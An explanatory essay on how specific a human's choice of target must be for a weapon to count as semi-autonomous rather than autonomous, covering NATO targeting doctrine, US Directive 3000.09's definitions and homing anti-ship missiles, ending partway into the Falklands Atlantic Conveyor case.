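# How Specific a Human's Choice of Target Must Be to Count as Human Selection

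## What it means for a human or a weapon to select a target

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon require that, once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to use force against it, but what it means to select one is much less clear. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that no authoritative account exists of what selecting a target involves, even though governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and many legal scholars base their definitions on it. The difficulty arises because people and guided weapons share the work. A person decides something before launch and the weapon's sensors and software settle the rest, but how much each settles can vary widely. People disagree about how specific the human's decision must be to count as selecting the target.

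### Six tanks on a road

Suppose six enemy tanks are driving in column along a valley road, and an officer has a guided weapon that can reach them. The officer could launch it under any of five instructions, running roughly from the most specific to the least:

1. Hit the lead tank.
2. Hit that column.
3. Hit any of these six listed vehicles.
4. Hit any tank in this valley in the next hour.
5. Hit any tank.

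Suppose also that the result is the same each time: the weapon destroys the lead tank. Who selected it?

Under the first instruction, the officer selected the tank. The weapon may steer itself for several kilometres and correct for the tank's movement, but if it hits any other tank, something has gone wrong. Under the second, the officer chose the six tanks together and left open which of them to hit. The weapon hits the lead tank because it came into view first, because it gave off the most heat, or because a programmer ranked leading vehicles above following ones. The officer certainly selected the column, but whether that amounts to selecting the tank is already open to argument.

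The third instruction lists the same six vehicles, but it is a different command. If the lead tank turns off into a farmyard, it is still on the list but may no longer be part of "that column". If a seventh tank joins, it is arguably part of the column, but it is not on the list. One could for this reason place the list above the column on the scale. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a drone swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

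The officer could give the fourth instruction without having seen a tank. It specifies a kind of object, a place and a time. If the six tanks had taken another road and a different company had driven through the valley, the weapon would have attacked that company and still carried out the order exactly. The fifth instruction specifies only the kind of object. It serves mainly to mark the end of the scale, since US policy, for example, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions.

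### The terms

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An operator is a person who operates a weapon system or the platform that carries it.

Many guided munitions carry a seeker, a sensor joined to a processor, which detects objects and steers the munition towards one of them. The processor compares the sensor's readings with a target profile, which is a stored description of, for instance, the signal a certain radar emits or the shape and heat of a certain vehicle. A profile usually describes a target class, meaning a kind of object defined by its features, such as "tank" or "enemy air-defence radar". Any object with those features will match.

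Sari starts from the everyday sense of "select", which is to choose between alternatives. That requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision that prefers one to the others. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target in this sense, and neither does a mine, which reacts to whatever sets it off. The weapon in the valley does select a target in this sense. The officer supplied the criteria, but the candidates and the decision came later, when the seeker had a tank, a lorry and perhaps a tractor in view and the software committed the weapon to the tank.

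Sari counts matching as selection, though one could object that matching is not choosing, because a weapon that attacks the first thing to fit its profile never compares one tank with another. Sari's view seems right, because the weapon's processing singled out one object for attack from everything in the valley, and no person had done so.

### Choosing an object and describing a kind

An officer who orders a strike on the lead tank has chosen a particular object, while one who orders a strike on any tank in the valley has only described a kind of object. The first officer has a specific tank in view, through binoculars, on a screen or in an intelligence file, and can ask whether its crew has abandoned it or whether there is a bus behind it. The second can ask only about tanks in general and about whatever is known of the valley, because the object that later fits the description may not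 have been there when the officer gave the order.

An officer who chooses a particular object can choose the wrong one, while an officer who describes a kind of object can get the description right and still hit something nobody had in mind, such as a tank that friendly troops captured the day before. Sari uses the word "individuation" for the step from a description to a particular target, in which somebody or something establishes which person or object to attack.

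The differences between the five orders need not show up in the software. Under any of them, the seeker receives coordinates, an image or a set of features, and a description can be so narrow that only one object fits it, like a tank with a certain number on its turret. In the 2014 essay *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre, who had helped to shape the Pentagon's policy, compares two weapons that attack radars. A pilot fires a homing missile at a particular radar, while an operator sends the Israeli Harpy to fly over a wide area until it detects a radar that meets its criteria. The Harpy stays in the air longer and probably searches a wider field, but the two seekers may work in the same way. Scharre thinks the key difference lies in the intended use and in what the operator has decided at launch.

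If that is correct, an inspector who had only the hardware could not always tell whether a human or the weapon selects the targets. Outsiders would also find this hard to check, because there is less evidence of what an operator knew and intended than of how the weapon was built.

### Selection as a series of filters

Armed forces treat target selection as a series of choices. NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, sets out a six-phase cycle, and most of the selection happens well before anyone launches a weapon.

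The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, begins by approving broad target sets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) lists examples that include ground forces, air defences and military supplies. In the first phase of the targeting cycle, the joint force commander determines the objectives and which of the approved sets are relevant to them.

In the second phase, target development, analysts move from sets of targets to particular objects. They locate an object, identify it and describe what it does for the enemy. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the evidence, and the object goes onto a candidate target list. A board then validates it by testing it against the commander's aims, the rules of engagement and international law. Objects that pass go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are limits on how or when to attack them. Protected objects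 go onto a no-strike list.

In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon or other means would produce the desired effect and how much harm to civilians to expect. In the fourth, the commander approves the joint prioritized target list, which amounts to a formal order to engage the targets on it. The fifth phase covers mission planning and the attack. Before firing, the attacking unit must have positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty, from eyesight, sensors or other means, that the object in front of it is a valid military objective. The sixth phase is an assessment of the results, which shape the next round.

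Six moving tanks would probably not go through the full targeting cycle. That cycle is for deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners know exist and have time to prepare for. When a target appears unexpectedly, or staff locate it too late for the full cycle, they use dynamic targeting, which applies the same kinds of filter in a much shorter sequence. When there is no time even for that, NATO speaks of combat engagement. Sari reads the doctrine as leaving the entire choice in such cases to the people carrying out the attack.

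But suppose the tanks did go through every filter. Then the Council selected the lead tank, in a way, when it approved ground forces as a target set. So did the analysts who proposed it, the board that validated it, the commander who approved the list, and the pilot who looked at it before firing. These acts fall at quite different points on the five-step scale. The Council's is close to "hit any tank" and the pilot's is "hit the lead tank". Someone can therefore truthfully say that a human selected the target of almost any weapon NATO might use, without saying who picked out this tank. The US definitions also depend on what "an operator" selected, but the person who approves a NATO target list is a commander who may never operate the weapon.

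Ekelhof, who attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, concludes that target selection is controlled from the top down, through several phases, and that much of it has no direct connection with the use of a weapon. In Ekelhof's view, the debate should therefore be about autonomous targeting, of which autonomous weapons are only a part. This is a fair correction to the picture of a lone soldier deciding whom to shoot. It does not resolve the valley case, though, because people can carry out every earlier phase of selection without anyone considering the particular tank that is destroyed.

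Sari proposes keeping a broad meaning of selection, from first identification to final approval, and asking which of these tasks people perform before they activate the weapon and which they leave to the weapon. This is probably the better question for understanding a given weapon, but it is less useful for applying a rule that requires a yes-or-no answer.

### What depends on the answer

Several rules depend on whether a human or the weapon selects the target. In the United States, a weapon meant to engage only what an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous. It does not need the special review by senior Pentagon officials that most weapons selecting their own targets must pass. Internationally, states are negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft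 of June 2026 excludes systems for which people have determined the specific target or group of targets, so whether people have made that choice would determine which weapons a future instrument covers.

The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An officer who has chosen the lead tank can check that tank before launch. If the weapon will find a tank after launch, it is much less clear who must check it and when.

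### Three tests

Three possible tests for human selection recur in arguments about particular weapons. Under the bounded-group test, a human selected the target if a human chose the object itself or a bounded group that contains it. Under the class test, a human need only have chosen the kind of object to attack. Under the every-member test, the strictest, a human must have individually chosen each object the weapon is free to hit. The tests give the following results for the five instructions.

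| Instruction | Bounded-group test | Class test | Every-member test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the lead tank | Human | Human | Human |
| Hit that column | Human | Human | Weapon, unless the officer picked out each tank |
| Hit any of these six listed vehicles | Human | Human | Human |
| Hit any tank in this valley in the next hour | Weapon | Human | Weapon |
| Hit any tank | Weapon | Human | Weapon |

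The class test, which counts choosing a class of targets as human selection, looks the weakest. Sari describes a common working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets and only match what they sense against profiles that people have set. If choosing the class were enough, a definition based on weapons selecting their own targets would cover almost no weapons.

The every-member test is attractive because it requires a person to have considered each thing that may be destroyed. (An even stricter reader might say that, even with the list, the weapon selected this tank out of the six, so only the first instruction counts as human selection.) But the test reclassifies much ordinary practice. A pilot who fires several missiles at a group of aircraft on a radar display, for example, may not have considered each aircraft separately. Scharre makes a similar argument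 against some proposed standards of human control, which would rule out homing munitions that every major military uses and nobody currently objects to.

US policy comes closest to the bounded-group test because it counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. Just Security notes that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded such a group must be, which matters in the valley example. If the valley is small enough and the hour short enough, an officer who knows that those six tanks are the only ones there has in effect ordered an attack on the column. If the officer does not know what is in the valley, the weapon selects the tank, even though the order is worded the same way.

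## The US rule: individual targets or specific target groups

The US version of the bounded-group test is based on a few glossary entries in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012, and a second replaced it in January 2023. Both classify weapons by who selects the target, but only the 2023 version explains how narrow a group of targets must be.

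### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Entry | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by "a human operator" | The same, but with "an operator" |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that "a human operator" has selected | The same, but with "an operator" |
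| Operator | A person who operates a weapon system | A person who operates a platform or weapon system |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or specific group is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target or specific group for engagement |
| Specific target group | No definition | A "discrete group of potential targets", with three examples and an exclusion |

Dropping the word "human" matters less than it might seem, because an operator is still defined as a person. The definition of "operator" is now slightly broader and clearly includes a pilot whose aircraft carries a missile.

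The last row is the important addition. In 2012 the Department of Defense used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it, so a reader could take it to include "enemy tanks of this model". The 2023 definition gives three examples: a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. It excludes general classes of target and specific types of target, such as one model of tank or aircraft.

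*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news report on the revision, described the core of the policy as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. If so, the Pentagon had presumably been reading the phrase narrowly all along, though an outsider could not have known that from the 2012 text.

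The new wording of "target selection" is harder to explain. Determining that something is to be attacked means making a decision, whereas identifying something can simply mean recognising it. The directive lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets". Read literally, it lets a weapon identify a potential target, but only an operator may identify a target *for engagement*. The older word was clearer, but the drafters probably did not want to change the meaning, because elsewhere they still refer to the operator's "decision to select".

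### "Specific", "discrete" and "particular"

The words "specific" and "particular" don't by themselves establish that a choice of target qualifies, because both also appear in the exclusion, where a "specific type of target" and a "particular model of tank" fail to qualify. The noun that follows them decides the matter. A formation consists of certain vehicles in a certain place at a given moment, so an identical formation that drives past an hour later is a different one. A model of tank has no location and includes any tank built to the design, even one that leaves the factory after the operator has given the order.

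"Discrete" also requires the group to have clear boundaries, so that someone could say which vehicles belong to it. Six tanks in column, with empty road in front and behind, are a discrete group. All the armour along a hundred kilometres of front probably is not, even if an analyst has counted it. The definition sets no maximum size, and probably could not, since a convoy of forty lorries can be as discrete as a pair.

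Under the US rule, the operator selects the group, but its members are only "potential" targets, so the operator need not have considered each tank. This makes the rule less strict than the every-member test. A list of six vehicles parked in six different places would also satisfy the rule, but as individual targets, because the operator selected each one.

All three examples are military units whose members move together. The definition leaves open whether people can count as a group for some other reason. For example, the twenty people who attended a certain meeting last Tuesday are a group with a fixed membership, but by Wednesday they may be in twenty different towns. The text supports treating them either as a specific target group or as twenty individual targets whom somebody must find one at a time.

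It is also unclear whether drawing a boundary on a map counts as selecting a specific target group. It seems not to, because in each of the three examples the group already exists when the operator selects it. But the exclusion mentions only classes and types, so one could argue that an operator who orders an attack on any tank in a valley between two and three o'clock has selected a discrete group, since the time and place limit which tanks are included. A sentence about areas would have removed the doubt.

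### "Intended to"

A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous if people intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The same weapon can satisfy both definitions, because the first depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what its makers and users intend.

Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The drones might therefore count as autonomous if classified by what they can do, but as semi-autonomous if classified by how people use them.

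The directive's review rules resolve the overlap according to how users intend to operate the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to function autonomously. A drone that could attack unaided would qualify for the exemption if its users always intended a person to choose the targets. It would not qualify if its makers added a setting for unsupervised attack, even if units normally left that setting off.

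Relying on intention makes sense because any homing missile can steer towards the wrong ship, and it would be odd if that mistake turned it into an autonomous weapon. But users can change what they intend without changing the weapon. The directive forbids the commanders of US forces in each region or function from letting a weapon be used outside its category without specific approval. An officer who sent a semi-autonomous weapon to hit any tank in a valley without that approval would break the policy.

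### What the weapon may do for itself

The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to perform a long list of functions:

- acquiring potential targets, which means detecting them and fixing on them with a sensor;
- tracking and identifying them;
- cueing them to an operator, for instance by marking them on a screen;
- prioritising the targets that the operator has selected;
- timing the shot;
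- steering itself towards the selected target in the last part of its flight.

The list is not exhaustive, but the definition requires that an operator keep control over the decision to select targets. It also covers homing munitions that find their target after launch, if the procedures for using them make it likely that the seeker will detect only selected targets.

The operator's choice turns "potential targets" into "selected" ones. Suppose the weapon's sensors detect nine vehicles, its software labels six of them as tanks, and a screen highlights those six. The operator selects all six. The weapon then ranks them, times its attack and steers itself to the first. The selection is the only human act in this sequence, and the operator may have relied entirely on the software's labels to make it.

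That one act is enough to make the weapon semi-autonomous. The definition does not set a minimum time for it or require the operator to look at anything besides the screen. Under a separate requirement, both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this phrase has no agreed meaning either. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

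### When the radio link fails

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that the weapons would not select and engage new targets if the link to the operator weakened or broke. A weapon could still finish an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. Each drone could then adjust its course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own cameras and software, and detonate on impact. If the 2012 rule had applied to Ukraine, the drones would have complied as long as they attacked only aircraft in the groups the operators had chosen.

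The 2023 directive does not contain this rule. A drone that began to choose its own targets whenever the enemy jammed it would probably still need senior review, because its designers would have intended it to act autonomously when jammed. But readers now have to infer this from the definitions, whereas the 2012 text gave designers a direct instruction. Keeping that instruction would have been useful, because jamming is one of the main reasons to build a drone that can attack without a communications link.

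### Which weapons skip the senior review

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

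Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging materiel (equipment and not people);
- supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
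- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels was new in 2023. The exemptions allow some weapons to select their own targets without the senior review. But an offensive weapon that uses explosives is usually exempt only if it counts as semi-autonomous, which requires an operator to have selected an individual target or a specific target group.

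The consequences are smaller than some press coverage has suggested. Horowitz stressed at the 2023 briefing that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids this additional review by officials outside the programme proposing it, but it still has to go through testing and a legal review, and its operators need training.

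Someone still has to decide whether the exemption applies. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record of that decision before development and again before fielding, and a working group can advise the armed service concerned if it asks. These records are internal, so outsiders may not learn how the Pentagon has classified a weapon, or why.

### The objection that selection can precede the search

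Gubrud (2015), arguing for an arms-control treaty in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, encountered this problem with the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. The manufacturer's video showed the missile searching for an enemy fleet, identifying one ship among several and planning its approach without contact with a person. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon and got no answer. A *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

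Gubrud objects that the 2012 definition lets an operator select a target that no sensor has yet found and send the weapon to hunt for it. A semi-autonomous weapon may detect, identify, prioritise and attack targets as long as a person has selected them, and the text did not require the selection to come after the search. Gubrud also asked whether an operator could specify the target by name, type, location, description, allegiance or pattern of behaviour. If the definition left this open, he asked, would the answers become more permissive as the technology improved?

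In an exchange that Gubrud recounts, Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Horowitz, who had not yet joined the Pentagon office that later revised it, replied by proposing to define semi-autonomous weapons by the targets that "a human has decided are to be engaged". They wanted to keep the word "decision" for people, because applying it to machines raises murky questions about intelligence and free will. They also pointed to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed on the noise of a ship's propellers. If such weapons are autonomous, they argued, then autonomous weapons have existed for decades and the whole debate is unwarranted.

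Gubrud objected that if a human need only nominate the target, even the killer robot in *The Terminator* might be semi-autonomous if a person had given it its orders. Whatever the missile is called, its onboard computer has to determine whether the object ahead is the enemy cruiser or a cruise liner. The computer scores how well the radar and infrared signals match its stored data, and the missile attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold has to be set below certainty, because otherwise the missile would never attack.

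The two sides are partly answering different questions. Scharre and Horowitz ask whose choice determines what the weapon is supposed to hit, and on that question they seem to be right. If an operator selects a flotilla and the missile sinks a ship outside it, the missile has failed by a standard that the operator set. Gubrud asks what happens at the moment of attack, when no person is there to notice that the ship is a liner. The operator's earlier choice does not help much then, because a missile seeking one particular cruiser can misidentify a liner as its target, just as a missile seeking any cruiser can.

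The exemption from senior review makes more sense if the review is meant to guard against a weapon destroying something that correctly matches its target description but that nobody had in mind. An operator reduces that danger by choosing a specific target. The exemption would be strange if the review were meant to catch weapons that might misidentify things, because a specific target may be just as hard to recognise.

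### How far the 2023 wording answers Gubrud

Under the 2023 text, an operator cannot select targets by type, because a type is not a specific target group. This directly answers one of Gubrud's questions. If the weapon finds a selected group but can attack only some of its members, it may prioritise among them itself. This answers another of Gubrud's questions, though the wording is repeated from the 2012 text.

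Gubrud's main point still holds under the new definitions, which don't require the weapon or the operator to have the target in view at the time of selection and don't limit how long the search may last. The closest thing to a limit is the requirement that engagements fit the commander's intentions about time and, since 2023, area. If an operator selects a flotilla from a satellite image at eight in the morning and a missile starts searching for it at ten, the missile may still count as semi-autonomous, provided it searches only for that flotilla.

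The *Terminator* example also still applies. The robot in the film has orders to kill one woman, Sarah Connor, who is an individual target even though she is hard to find. The robot has little more than her name and the city she lives in, so it works through the Sarah Connors in the telephone directory. Whoever sent it had one person in mind but gave it a description that fitted several. The 2023 definition makes clear that an operator must choose a particular person, object or group, but it does not specify how well the weapon must be able to distinguish that target from others.

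Gubrud's proposals would forbid autonomous weapons to seek "generic target classes", which is close to the line the Pentagon drew eight years later, but much of the disagreement remains. Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous once it needs no further human intervention to complete an attack, and would then exempt certain existing kinds by name. For weapons that fall just short of this definition, an accountable operator would have to act whenever the system chose between possible targets or identified a sensor reading as the selected target. The Pentagon's list of permitted functions leaves both steps to the weapon.

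### The update ordered in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's current name for the secretary of defense) 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. It also called for annual reviews. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted.

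The memorandum does not mention target groups or the definition of semi-autonomous weapons. It generally aims to speed up the adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for systems that respect the chain of command. An update could speed up the senior review without changing the definitions, or it could widen the exemption and keep the review as it is. For example, if the Pentagon deleted the sentence that excludes classes and types, programme managers could again argue that "enemy air-defence radars" are a specific target group and that their weapon needs no senior review.

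In Just Security in July 2026, Noah Tan instead urged the Pentagon to set tighter bounds on a specific target group. Tan thought the three examples and the repeated word "particular" could suggest that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad. This is more cautious than necessary, because the 2023 text explicitly excludes general classes. Tan's case is much stronger for groups that start out specific and then change, such as the tank formation that scatters, because the definition describes a group at the moment of selection and does not cover how long the selection lasts.

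Tan does not propose a wording. A limit on numbers would be arbitrary, for the reason given above. It would probably help more to require that there still be some basis, at the moment of attack, for saying the vehicle belongs to the group the operator selected. The Pentagon might resist this because it would have to explain what counts as a basis when nobody is watching.

Tan also thinks the directive may address autonomy at the wrong stage. It classifies weapons, but AI systems increasingly help plan operations and propose targets before anyone chooses a weapon. If software assembles a target group and an operator approves it, the weapon is semi-autonomous however little the operator contributed. Some members of Congress share the concern. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according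 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The Senate committee's draft, finished in June 2026, would write the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to record target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These records could help investigators establish what an operator had selected.

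Searches in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no revised directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without publicity, but even then a 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Until a new text appears, the 2023 definitions are the latest public statement of the US rule.

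## Homing missiles that find their target after launch

Some missiles lock on to a target before launch, so the crew can check what the seeker has found. With lock-on after launch, the crew fires at something the seeker cannot yet detect, usually because it is too far away or below the horizon, and nobody has to check what the seeker eventually finds. US policy still treats many such missiles as semi-autonomous, on the grounds that a person chose the target. Anti-ship missiles are a good test of this reasoning, because ships move during the flight and a simple radar seeker may be unable to tell a warship from a freighter.

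### From an estimated position to a lock

Suppose the captain of a frigate wants to sink a particular enemy destroyer 100 nautical miles away. The frigate's radar cannot normally detect a ship at that distance, so a helicopter, patrol aircraft or submarine has to report the destroyer's position. The crew enters the position into the fire-control computer, along with the destroyer's course and speed if they know them, and the computer calculates where the destroyer should be when the missile arrives.

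The missile flies most of the way without searching for anything. The American Harpoon, for example, uses inertial navigation, estimating its position by measuring its own movements. Its maker, Boeing, says that satellite positioning helps correct the estimate in the current version. The missile flies low and keeps its radar off, because a transmitting radar could warn the destroyer.

The seeker switches on at a set distance from the target's expected position and sweeps the sea ahead. The missile can find and attack only what is within this search area. When the seeker detects an echo that fits its target profile, it locks on, follows the echo and steers the missile towards it. On an older missile, the profile may be little more than a large echo in roughly the right place.

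The captain chose a destroyer, but the missile received a position and a description of an echo. It will hit the destroyer only if the destroyer is in the search area and the seeker does not lock on to something else there.

Scharre describes a similar case in air combat, where a pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot never sees a picture of the aircraft, only computer output based on radar and other data. If the missile locks on after launch, it carries no data about that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. The pilot has to rely on tactics and procedures to ensure that only the intended aircraft will be there.

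### What US policy expects of the operator

The current US directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), includes those procedures in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A lock-on-after-launch munition is semi-autonomous if it relies on them to "maximize the probability" that the seeker's "acquisition basket" (in effect, its search area) contains only targets that an operator selected when the seeker switches on.

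"Maximize" does not set a minimum, so a crew in a crowded strait could meet this condition by doing everything possible to keep other ships out of the basket, even with only an even chance of succeeding. The condition also applies only at the moment when the seeker switches on. If the basket is empty then and the missile keeps searching, a ship that nobody selected may come into view a few minutes later. This condition does not prevent a long search, though the drafters presumably did not mean to allow one, and the directive's separate limits on time and area should help to prevent it.

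The US delegation gave the GGE a simpler account in its September 2025 working paper, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. According to a passage that Sari quotes, the operator generally fires when he or she "anticipates that weapon will find and 'lock on' to the target" that he or she intends to strike. The passage describes competent use well, but it does not distinguish an operator who relies on a fresh radar contact from one who is guessing.

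The same paper describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can start and complete every action needed to engage a target without an operator. That description would fit the frigate's missile. The US government doesn't count such missiles as autonomous weapons because the operator has already chosen the target, and it wants any international definition to exclude them too.

### How far the ship can move

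An operator's expectation can only be as good as the information behind it, and that information becomes less accurate while the missile is in the air. A missile flying at 480 knots takes 12.5 minutes to cover 100 nautical miles. In that time, a ship travelling at 30 knots can move 6.25 nautical miles. If the ship's course is unknown, it could be anywhere in a circle with that radius, an area of about 123 square nautical miles.

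More generally, if a missile with speed *V* flies a distance *D* towards a ship with top speed *v*, the radius of the circle is *Dv/V* and its area is π(*Dv/V*)². At the speeds above, the radius is one-sixteenth of the distance flown. Doubling that distance quadruples the area, while doubling the missile's speed cuts the area to a quarter, or about 31 square nautical miles in this example.

The calculation assumes that the crew knew exactly where the ship was at launch, but an old report can easily enlarge the area more than a long flight does. If the report was already 30 minutes old at launch, the ship has had 42.5 minutes to move by the time the missile arrives. The radius is then 21.25 nautical miles and the area about 1,420 square nautical miles, more than eleven times as large.

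Knowing the ship's course greatly reduces the area it could be in. If the position is fresh and the firing crew can be sure that the destroyer will keep a steady course within 30 degrees of its last known heading, at between 20 and 30 knots, that area shrinks to about 11 square nautical miles. But the destroyer's crew can make this prediction wrong by turning, and they are especially likely to turn if they detect the launch.

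A large circle does not matter much if the destroyer is the only ship in it. As a rough model, suppose other ships are spread randomly over the sea. If a circle of a given size contains *k* other ships on average, the chance that it contains none is e^(−*k*). The table applies this formula to a quiet stretch of sea and a busy one.

| Distance flown and age of position | Area the ship may be in (square nautical miles) | Chance of no other ship there, at one per 1,000 square nautical miles | Chance of no other ship there, at one per 100 square nautical miles |
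|---|---|---|---|
| 67 nautical miles, fresh | 55 | 95% | 58% |
| 100 nautical miles, fresh | 123 | 88% | 29% |
| 250 nautical miles, fresh | 767 | 46% | Below 0.1% |
| 100 nautical miles, 30 minutes old | 1,420 | 24% | Below 0.1% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because real ships follow shipping lanes and warships often sail in groups. The missile also won't necessarily hit another ship in the circle, since the crew may set it to search only where the destroyer is most likely to be, or the seeker may detect the destroyer first. But if the seeker cannot distinguish between ships and is equally likely to lock on to any of them, one other ship reduces the chance of hitting the destroyer to a half, and nine others reduce it to a tenth.

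When the destroyer is only one of ten ships the missile might hit, it is hard to say that the captain selected it, whatever the captain intended. In effect, the order is to hit one of the ships in that circle. This could still be human selection under the US rule if all ten ships belong to one enemy flotilla and the captain has chosen to attack the flotilla, but not if some of them are passing merchant ships.

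### Harpoon and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile

A crew firing a Harpoon can adjust how much the missile searches by setting its radar to switch on nearer to the target's expected position or farther from it, according to the reference entry *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*. Switching on late requires a more precise position, but gives the enemy less chance to fool the radar with electronic countermeasures. It should also leave fewer other ships within the seeker's view, but the missile may miss the intended ship altogether.

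If the crew knows the direction of the target but not its distance, they can use a bearing-only launch. The missile flies in that general direction, and its radar starts searching much earlier in the flight. Suppose the radar can find ships up to 10 degrees either side of the bearing, out to 67 nautical miles, a little less than the range that Boeing gives. That wedge covers about 780 square nautical miles, roughly fourteen times the area of the circle for a fresh position at the same range. If a merchant ship is on the same bearing as the destroyer but closer, the radar will probably detect the merchant ship first.

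Whether a person has selected the target of a bearing-only launch depends on what the crew knows. If a submarine crew has tracked the sound of one destroyer for an hour and has good reason to think that no other ship is nearby, they have chosen a ship, even though they don't know how far away it is. Another crew could launch a missile with the same settings knowing only that the enemy is somewhere to the north, and they would have chosen only the direction to fire in.

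Harpoon's original purpose made this less of a problem. Its designers meant it to sink warships in the open ocean, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *AGM-84 Harpoon*. The first ship-launched version had a range of 92.6 kilometres (50 nautical miles), according to the think tank CSIS. At that distance, the circle covers only about 31 square nautical miles. In a busy strait, however, the missile would often have other ships to lock on to.

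The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which entered US service in the early 1980s, had a much longer range, usually given as about 250 nautical miles. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), the crew fired it at an enemy ship using a bearing and an estimated range. If the missile had found nothing after flying that distance, it flew a search pattern over the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch.

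At 480 knots, the missile takes about 31 minutes to fly 250 nautical miles, by which time the ship could be anywhere within the 767 square nautical miles shown in the table. The area keeps growing while the missile searches it, and after another ten minutes it is about 1,340 square nautical miles. The US Navy never used the missile in combat and no longer has it.

Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, classes the Tomahawk as autonomous but ordinary fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous. In Work's account, a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. But Work also says the crew fired the Tomahawk at an enemy ship, so they had chosen a target before activating the missile, much as a Harpoon crew would. The classification is reasonable, but it seems to depend more on how large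 an area the missile had to search than on whether the crew chose a target before activating it.

### The loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*

During the Falklands War, missiles of this type hit a ship that the pilots who fired them had probably not chosen. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine navy jets set out to attack the British carrier group, each carrying one Exocet, a French anti-ship missile. The pilots found ships on their radar, fired from well beyond visual range and turned for home. An Exocet, like a Harpoon, flies towards an expected position before it switches on its own radar.

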